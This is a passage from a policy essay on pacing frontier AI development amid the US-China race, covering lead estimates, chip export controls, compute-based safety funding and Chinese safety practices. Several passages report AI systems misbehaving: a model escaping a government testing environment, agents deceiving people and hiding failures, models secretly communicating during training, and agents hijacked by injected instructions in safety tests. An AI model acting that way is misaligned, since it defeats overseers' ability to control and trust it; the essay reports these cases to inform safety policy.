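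The second step carries Amodei's condition that democracies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, as Bauschard reports.

Altman agreed the same day and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. The US and Chinese governments did not take up the proposal, although on November 20, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), China's record of the meeting contains little more detail.

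### How much delay a lead allows

If American companies are six months ahead and stop just short of the dangerous level, Chinese developers moving at the Americans' previous pace would reach the same point six months later. Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't gain any more time. At half speed, the Americans would take twelve months to use up their lead, but they would make six months of progress in that time, so the delay would still be six months.

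The delay can be longer than the lead only if the follower slows down too, as it does in Gan's model when it has less left to copy. The longest delay that keeps the leader in front is then

delay = lead ÷ follower's speed

where the follower's speed is a fraction of the leader's usual speed.

| American lead | Follower keeps full speed | Follower slows to 75% | Follower slows to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
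| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |

The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if America halted. These estimates correspond roughly to the middle row and the last column of the table. That gives just enough time for the shorter of Amodei's two figures, one year, but no entry in the table reaches the longer one, two years.

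These are also upper limits. A leader that used all of this time would finish level with China, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A leader that started six months ahead and kept two months of that lead could delay by four to eight months. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but that can be true only if something also slows China.

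### How far ahead the United States is

Most current estimates put the US lead over China in AI at close to six months. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, gave that figure in October 2026 and warned against trading safety for the lead, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally say the same. The technology writer Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November. The Cipher Brief reports estimates of three to six months from the Chinese company DeepSeek and about seven months from Epoch AI.

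A comment on Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, shows how to derive such a number. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23, scores 162 on it. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first American model to pass that score, on April 23, six months earlier.

Other measures make the race look closer. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in a ranking based on the quality of their answers, according to a Stanford report quoted by Futurism. The two results are compatible, since gaining a few percent can take months. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, claimed in July that its K3 model was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Fable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire answers that claim by citing a joint assessment by the American and British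 governments.

All these estimates depend mainly on models that outsiders can use. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China has unreleased models whose abilities are hard to judge. American companies have them too, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than estimated.

A one-month lead may also come to represent more progress. If AI speeds up research in American companies first, they will get more done each month, and a follower without the same help will take longer to catch up. But if Chinese developers quickly automate their own research after seeing how the Americans did it, they will catch up sooner.

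### If the safety work takes longer than the lead

Six months is half of one year and a quarter of two, and some researchers think even two years would be far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one (quoted in Noah Smith, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, 2026).

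Suppose, using invented numbers, that the American risk of catastrophe starts at 30% and falls by 1.5 points with each month of safety work, reaching 3% after 18 months. Suppose also that the risk is 40% if China arrives first, and that the American lead leaves time for six months of that work.

| Choice | First to arrive | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra safety work | United States | 30% |
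| Six months of safety work, using the whole lead | United States | 21% |
| Eighteen months of safety work while China races | China | 40% |
| Eighteen months of safety work while China also waits | United States | 3% |

Using the lead to wait while safety work continues lowers the risk by 9 points, so it is well worth doing even though the work would remain unfinished. Getting China to wait too lowers the risk by another 18 points. Continuing to wait alone after the lead runs out is the worst of the four options, which is why Amodei limits the wait to the length of the lead.

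But the limit depends on the safety differential. If the Chinese risk were 20% instead of 40%, it would hardly matter for safety who arrived first once the Americans had used up their lead. Fear of Chinese domination would then be the only reason to stop the safety work after six months.

The example also assumes that every month of work lowers the risk, but some problems may not have partial solutions. If researchers needed a new alignment method and hadn't found it after six months, the United States would have used up its lead and the risk would still be 30%.

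Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then go as slowly as it could without losing while looking for ways to slow China down. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two men disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. If a year of good work is enough, a lead plus some caution could provide most of the time needed, but if it takes five years, no plausible American lead would be nearly long enough.

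### Part 2 and Anthropic's own delays

Amodei published his second essay on November 30, eleven weeks after the first. It outlines a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
3. Every leading company accepts embedded evaluators.
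4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
5. Pacing holds back models that pass certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The law would be a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it would not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back.

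Anthropic is trying a weaker version itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently didn't expect the delays to cost the company much, which could mean either that caution is good for business or that the delays are small.

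Lifland estimated how much time each measure would buy. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, these delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks that last figure is slightly too low and calls the estimates for the legal wait highly uncertain.

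On these figures, the proposed law would fit within a six-month American lead and would be a sensible use of it. But it would provide at most five months of the year or two that Amodei's first essay says would help, unless the agency lengthened the wait or the fifth element added much more time.

### What has to go right

A government determined never to fall behind China has to plan for the shortest lead it considers plausible. If its advisers' estimates range from three to nine months, it can count on only three for safety work. Better intelligence about Chinese models would therefore give the United States more time for safety without lengthening its lead.

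American companies also have to slow down together, since their leads over one another are much shorter than the national lead over China. Anton Leicht, in his discussion with Singer, points out that the companies haven't agreed on what pacing means. It could mean limiting a model's capabilities, the computing power used for research, or the share of resources devoted to new systems. He adds that if one major developer refuses, the risk remains almost as high. OpenAI and Google would also have to trust that Anthropic's 14 days were really 14 days, and the embedded evaluators are partly meant to give them that assurance.

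In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf doubts that the industry can police itself, especially when Amodei, who is proposing the rules, runs the company that is winning. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection to the voluntary version of the first step, but it applies less to the law in Part 2, which would let the government block a model.

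A private agreement to slow down may also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement, and a promise by rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like that. A good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would endanger the public. Leicht notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. If Congress passed a statute that set the same limit for every company, it would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal.

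Theft could suddenly eliminate the lead. In *AI 2027*, stealing an American model cuts the Chinese project's lag from about six months to about two. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that this could easily happen in reality. In July the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's internal code. Code is not the same as a finished model, but a state's hackers would have far more resources than a start-up. Harjas warns that if they stole an AI that could do research by itself, American companies would have no lead left to use for safety.

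A pause makes theft more damaging. The leader would hold back its most capable model for months, giving thieves more time to take it, and a successful theft would end the pause early. If it happened three months into a six-month pause, China would catch up immediately and the remaining three months would be lost, though China would still have fewer chips to run the model on. Harjas concludes that American companies shouldn't advance the frontier until they can defend against state hackers. Amodei's plan would be safer if companies used some of the early months of a slowdown to improve security.

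Finally, someone has to decide when to stop. In *AI 2027*, the company discovers in time that its AI is deceiving it. But this year, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI learned only after the attack on Hugging Face that its models had spent months in training with access to what amounted to a shared message board. A company that plans to pause at the first clear sign of danger could miss the sign, or see it only a few weeks before the next system arrives.

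The waiting period in Part 2 reduces this problem because it would apply to every significantly more capable model, whether or not anyone had seen a warning. Someone would still have to judge which models qualify. Blocking a particular model is harder, and although Lifland supports giving the government that power, he thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because people know so little about measuring these risks.

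### Would slowing down help China?

The most common objection is that the proposal would help China, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge. Neither objection quite fits Amodei's proposal, since he would limit the slowdown to what the American lead allows and wants training to continue.

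Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, has a better argument. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes him as saying that a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may never catch up, because the leader's AI keeps building better AI. If so, slowing down for a month too long would be much worse than slowing down for a month too little, and a government should keep a large reserve.

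But the same reasoning implies that America's lead should now be growing, in which case a few weeks of delay would do it little harm. So far there is no sign of this. A witness at a congressional hearing in spring 2026 put China about seven months behind, according to AEI, and most estimates this autumn are about six. Brose may still be right about AI that improves itself with very little human help, which neither country has yet. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America has room to slow down anyway, mainly because it has about nine times as much computing power as China.

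A long lead could also provoke the sabotage or attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. Bauschard cites an FP Analytics report that lists a Chinese move against Taiwan as another possible response. A visible slowdown could calm China's fears, but only if China believed that America was using the time for safety and not to prepare a final sprint.

### Would the leader ever stop?

Critics on the other side expect that the leader will always find a reason to continue. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic three days before Amodei's first essay. In a passage quoted by Smith, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing straight to superintelligence. Karpf observes that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic pushes other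 companies to race by racing to stay in front, even if it also raises their safety standards.

Amodei's condition makes it easy to keep postponing the pause. The leader can say that slowing down is too risky when its lead is short, and that a few more months of racing would make a later pause longer and more useful when its lead is long. Either claim could be true each time the leader makes it, yet the pause might never come. Anthropic's February policy has a similar weakness, since one of its promises to delay also depends on the size of Anthropic's lead.

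The record so far is better than the harshest critics suggest. Amodei changed his mind, and Anthropic is delaying a training run without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when it was close to launch. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But the companies could reverse all of these decisions, and none has lasted more than a few months.

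A commitment would be more convincing if it stated in advance how much of the lead the companies would use and what would make them start, and if someone outside the companies could enforce it. By Lifland's estimates, Anthropic's two voluntary delays would together use about one month of America's six-month lead, provided Anthropic keeps the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff.

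## Keeping ahead through chips instead of haste

A country with much more computing power than its rival might stay ahead without hurrying and still have chips left over for safety work. It could build this compute lead by buying more chips or by stopping its rival from buying them. The critics, by contrast, assume that staying ahead of a close rival requires speed.

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, argues that the United States is already in this position. In Parrack's version of pacing, companies cap the compute they use for research and development but continue to deploy AI. Parrack thinks America's compute advantage, about nine to one, is worth more than its models' lead of a few months. Other estimates of the compute advantage are similar, including Dan Wang's in Freedom Frequency, which is about seven to one.

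### How a compute lead could pay for safety

No single American company controls all of the country's chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast as a result. Extra compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some experiments can't start until others finish. The 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, which fits the rule in Gan's model that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress.

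By the same rule, a company that gives up half of its research compute loses only about 30% of its speed. The table applies the rule to Parrack's figures, assuming that the American company's AI is as capable as its Chinese counterpart's.

| Compute for capability research, relative to the Chinese company | Research speed, relative to the Chinese company | Share of research compute freed for safety and security |
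| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 times | 1.9 times | None |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 43% |
| The same | The same | 71% |

The middle row shows Parrack's central claim, that the American company's lead still grows while the company spends over two fifths of its research compute on safety and security.

The amount of compute this could free is large compared with what companies probably use for safety now. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative American company that puts 64% of its compute into capability research and 4% into other research, such as safety. If a Chinese competitor also put 64% into capability research, the American company could cut its share to about 18% and still match the competitor's pace. That would free more than ten times as much compute as it uses for other research.

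A compute lead could also give American companies more time than their lead in months alone. Suppose they are six months ahead and, at full speed, a year away from a dangerous level of capability. Chinese developers working about half as fast would need nearly 34 months to reach that level. The American companies could therefore take almost two years longer than they would at full speed and still get there first.

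That calculation assumes that Chinese developers copy nothing, but the recent record suggests they copy a lot. If American research were 1.9 times as fast and China relied on its own work, the American lead should have grown quickly, but it has stayed at roughly six months. Either compute matters less than Parrack thinks, or almost half of China's progress comes from copying. If copying continued to close the gap at today's rate, the Americans would have only their current six-month lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. There would then be less to copy, as in Gan's model, so the true figure is probably between six months and two years.

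Parrack also argues that pacing might slow a company only a little, because racing causes mistakes that lead to delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations that its misaligned agents may have affected them. If such setbacks waste two months of every year, a company that avoided them all could shift about 30% of its research compute to other work and finish the year no further behind.

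This is a good argument for a mild slowdown but not for a severe one. Cutting capability research from 64% of compute to 15%, as Larsen and Dean suggest, would roughly halve a company's research speed, so the company would come out ahead only if the cut prevented setbacks that would otherwise waste more than half the year. Pacing prevents setbacks only if the company uses the time to secure its systems and understand its models.

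Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that safety work slows an organisation by more than the time the work itself takes, because people have to coordinate. But a company 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart could lose almost half its speed to coordination before falling to the same pace.

### Three ways the advantage could fail

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. Comparing the two countries' totals suggests a partial answer. If China had 10 chips and the United States had 90, and China put 5 into a single research project, an American company could match the project with 5 chips. The United States would have 85 left for everything else, 17 times as many as China. If four American companies each matched the project separately, the United States would have 70 left, still 14 times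 as many as China.

However, this works only if each American company has enough chips of its own, because China could pool its chips in a single project. If the leading Chinese developer holds half of China's compute, pooling would cut the American company's compute advantage from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and its research would be only 1.3 times as fast as the pooled project's. If the Chinese developer holds a quarter, the pooled project would be slightly faster than the American company. American companies might then need to pool their own chips, which would probably require government help.

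Parrack also worries that export controls could fail while the United States is going slowly. If Chinese companies doubled their compute, the American advantage in research speed would again fall to about 1.3 times. But this would take time, since China would have to buy or make the chips, install them and find power for them. A company that is pacing still owns its chips and could return them to capability research quickly. The danger is greater if China smuggles chips, because the United States might not notice until too late.

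The last objection is that the United States might slow down too much and let China pull ahead. By Parrack's figures, an American company that returned to full speed could close a two-month gap in a little over two months. But Parrack assumes that both sides' AI is equally good at research. If a Chinese lead came from AI that made research at least twice as fast, it could outweigh the American advantage in chips. The United States therefore can't rely on catching up once AI does most of the research, and should keep some of its lead in time as well as its advantage in chips.

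### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

American Compass' *Trump's reversal on AI chips is a historic blunder* explains that the controls aim to give the United States the largest possible lead in AI compute. Washington has changed the controls repeatedly.

| Date | What Washington did |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
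| 2023 and 2024 | Tightened the rules, partly to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within them |
| January to May 2025 | Announced licensing rules for most of the world, then withdrew them before the main obligations took effect |
| April 2025 | Blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China |
| July 2025 | Agreed to allow H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Said it would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government |
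| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming a refusal |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres |

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the administration did not replace the worldwide rules when it withdrew them in May 2025. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the H200 decision followed a meeting between Trump and Xi and excluded Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell series. American Compass criticised renewed sales for giving up a strategic advantage for short-term profit.

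Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A new rule meant to stop this took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Smuggling has also weakened the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls rely on officials to check who uses a chip after its sale and to detect shipments through third countries, but give them no way to do either.

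### How much the controls widened the gap

The export controls matter, because Chinese companies still want the chips they restrict. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek rely mainly on Nvidia, although Chinese hardware is improving. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment also make it more expensive for China to produce replacements on a large scale.

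But the nine-to-one ratio doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because American companies also have far more money to spend on chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, about 4.5 times Alibaba's planned yearly average. Even if both companies could buy the same chips at the same prices, Microsoft could buy far more. The controls may explain part of this difference in spending, though, since Alibaba might invest more if it could buy the best chips.

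The controls probably widened a gap that would have been large anyway. If so, ending them would not immediately erase the American advantage, but it could leave much less room for safety work. A leading company with 3.5 times the research compute of its Chinese counterpart could free 71% of its research compute and still match that counterpart, but if its advantage fell to 2 times, it could free only 50%.

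### When cheaper chips make AI safer

A compute lead makes safety affordable, but developers might not spend it on safety. Jensen and colleagues study this choice in a model where developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Whoever has better performance is more likely to win, but improving performance can also make a system harder to keep safe:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

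safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here safety means the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

If the developers are identical, cheaper compute for all of them improves safety only when θ is below α/β. In the main example, α and β are both 0.5, so θ must be below 1. Suppose a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles its compute for both purposes. If θ is 2, its chance falls to about 86%, and if θ is 0.5, it rises to about 91%. More chips make AI more dangerous if the safety problem grows faster than the developer's ability to solve it, unless the developer devotes a larger share of its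 compute to safety.

The model better supports giving one developer a large compute subsidy. If that developer's compute is cheap enough, its competitors can hardly compete, and it can concentrate on safety. In principle, this can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small. But a smaller subsidy can increase the danger, because the developer that receives it may put more into performance, while a competitor that falls further behind may cut corners.

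America's advantage is probably too small for the best case. In the model, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If β is 0.5 and both sides devote the same share of compute to performance, a company with 3.5 times the compute of its only competitor wins 65% of the time. Even a pooled American project with nine times China's compute would win only 75% of the time, so the Chinese project would still have good reason to race.

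Jensen and colleagues also test whether subsidising the more careful developer helps, as advocates of an American lead would expect. It does if that developer thinks safety is much harder than its competitor does and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes things worse. And if being careful means minding a disaster more, subsidising the less careful developer is often safer. That developer feels less pressure to cut corners when it is ahead, and the more careful one cuts fewer corners when behind than its competitor would.

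This result suggests that export controls could make a careless Chinese developer more careless by putting it further behind. But the subsidies in the model differ from export controls, and a developer that can't get chips may also build a weaker AI system, which could be less dangerous even with worse precautions. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims at selected values rather than proving them, so their results are better evidence that the effects can occur than of how large they are.

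### Chinese chipmaking and more efficient methods

Controls may help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that subsidies never gave companies such as Huawei and Cambricon this market. This seems right, but demand alone doesn't remove the shortage of chipmaking equipment.

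The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement of export controls remains mediocre. Strong enforcement that also covers key equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. A compute lead could therefore last long enough if very powerful AI arrives this decade. If it arrives later, the controls may have gained time early in the race, when safety work is less useful, and left China with a stronger chip industry by the time the race becomes dangerous.

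More efficient methods don't necessarily cancel the advantage from chip controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an argument that controls may speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute better. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a new method. The gap narrows only if the method helps the side with less compute more, or if that side keeps it secret. Chinese companies often publish their methods, so American companies can use them too.

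Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps the follower, which saves compute that the American company had to use. The United States would therefore get more from its chips if its companies also protected their models. Parrack lists time to improve security as one benefit of pacing.

### Chip controls and an agreement with China

Denying chips to China to keep a compute lead could also increase hostility, which makes a race more dangerous in the 2013 model and might prevent a safety agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He still thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that limits both sides.

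Anthropic makes a related case for chip controls, arguing that the United States is most likely to succeed in discussing safety with China if it defends its compute advantage. Pressure could help those talks succeed, but only if China expects something in return. The obvious concession would be more chips, which would reduce the advantage that lets the United States pace its AI development.

The Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres took effect one day before Trump announced joint guardrails with Xi. The new restriction therefore did not stop the two countries from reaching at least a vague understanding, though it may have made a more detailed agreement harder.

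### Spare chips and competition at home

The greatest weakness of relying on chips to stay ahead is that a company may use its extra compute to go faster. If two American companies had the same chips, and one used only enough of them to match its Chinese counterpart while the other used them all for capability research, the first would advance about half as fast. China would not overtake it for a while, but it could quickly lose customers and staff at home.

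IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes giving companies incentives to move resources from dangerous kinds of automated AI research into safety work or wider use of AI, once that research passes set thresholds. Larsen and Dean propose having independent auditors verify how each company uses its compute, then capping the share of compute that goes to capability research. Their 15% cap, if it began in January 2027, would delay the period of fastest AI progress by about a year. The cap would remove much of the commercial penalty for slowing down if it applied to every leading American company, and companies could earn money by using many of the freed chips to serve customers.

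On Parrack's figures, such a cap would reduce the lead over China only slightly. An American company at 15% would do research about 9% more slowly than a Chinese counterpart at 64%. Ignoring copying, the Chinese company would therefore catch up by about one month of its own progress over a year.

The first step of the critics' argument therefore doesn't apply to the chip route as far as China is concerned, because a large compute lead lets American companies stay ahead without cutting safety effort. This is temporary, since China will eventually make more of its own chips, and it works only if a rule makes the American companies go slower than they could. Larsen and Dean think even the extra year their cap would provide is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

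## How Chinese developers respond to an American race

The safety differential depends on how careful Chinese developers are, and an American race could change that in either direction. They could hurry too, or they could become more careful after seeing what goes wrong with American models. They could also be responding mainly to their own government and customers, in which case American racing would make little difference.

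Chinese models have had much weaker safeguards against misuse than the best American ones, but several Chinese companies did more about safety in the autumn of 2026. Nobody has shown that American racing caused either.

### The race as a Chinese engineer sees it

On September 13, 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral in China. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to do this as well as he does within six months or a year. He wrote that if he slacked off or even sabotaged the training, other companies' models would advance and end his career anyway. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates his conclusion as "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

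Liu also has a reason to want American companies to lose. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI available to everyone, and he compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The comparison is absurd, but Liu, much like Amodei, thinks the wrong people would control the technology if his own side fell behind. In the 2013 model, this is high enmity, which makes both sides less careful.

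One engineer's post is weak evidence about how DeepSeek tests its models. Liu works on speed, not safety, and the "other companies" he worries about could be Chinese. But Zhang found the comments on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive, and some dismissed Amodei's warnings about AI as alarmism. American rivalry could make Chinese AI less safe even if no developer rushes. When an American executive warns about AI and also demands that chips be kept from China, Chinese engineers have a reason to ignore the warning.

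### Official anger and wider doubts

Chinese officials responded mostly to the part of Amodei's September essay about China. The commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering.

Some Chinese experts make the same argument as the American critics of racing. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who thinks Washington's focus on containing China risks pushing safety aside. Xin was speaking to the Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in printing this, but Trump's statements about slowing down give his view some support.

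In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) looked beyond the official statements and found more scepticism than rejection. Many Chinese commentators questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response, but Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the wider community is not embracing the idea. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

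The difference between scepticism and rejection matters if the two countries are in a trust dilemma. A government that rejects pacing will race whatever the Americans do, while one that doubts American motives might hold back if it could see American companies slowing down. A federal safety law might also help. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts ask why the United States leads the conversation on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework. But the experts who are open to pacing don't run China's AI companies or its government, so their interest shows only that a deal might be possible.

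### How the safeguards compare

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, reported the largest measured gap. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. One test combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals. Another gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

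In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, the model tried to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

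| Test | Run by | Chinese model | American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak | CAISI, 2025 | 94% (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 8% |
| Rate at which hijacked agents obeyed | CAISI, 2025 | 12 times the American rate (DeepSeek R1-0528) | Baseline |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target | UK AISI and CAISI, 2026 | 0 of 41 (Kimi K3) | About 20 of 41 for the best models |
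| Average progress through the network attack | UK AISI and CAISI, 2026 | 17 of 32 steps (Kimi K3) | 28.5 of 32 steps for the best models |

Only the first two rows compare safeguards. In the 2026 tests, the agencies switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. So the American models were more dangerous with their safeguards off, but the public gets them with protections that Kimi K3 effectively lacked.

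CAISI also has a stake in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 findings as proof that "American AI dominates". But Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found something similar when it monitored models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 on Concordia's safeguard tests. Google was among the 15 developers, so the divide was partly between two American companies and everyone else.

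Part of the gap exists because leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run and modify them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that once a model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor or ban users, and users can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. A Chinese company could test an open model thoroughly and still have fewer ways to prevent its misuse than OpenAI has. But the company chooses to publish the weights, so this doesn't excuse the gap.

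There is much less evidence of a gap between Chinese and American models in the risk of losing control of them, the danger that matters most to the safety case for racing. According to an American security firm, Kimi K3 broke out of a British government testing environment. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have had similar breaches. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents powered by Chinese models have also learned to deceive people and conceal failure, much like American ones.

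The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a November report on Chinese models that ordinary tests might miss some differences. If so, the true gap could be larger than these results suggest. But the committee was also arguing for an American alternative to Chinese open models, and it is hard to use a difference as evidence if tests can't detect it.

### What Chinese companies changed in 2026

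Chinese companies started from a very low level of disclosure. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the results:

- For 31 releases, the company had published safety results for that specific model.
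- For only 9 of those, the results were available by the launch date.
- For 813 releases, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all.

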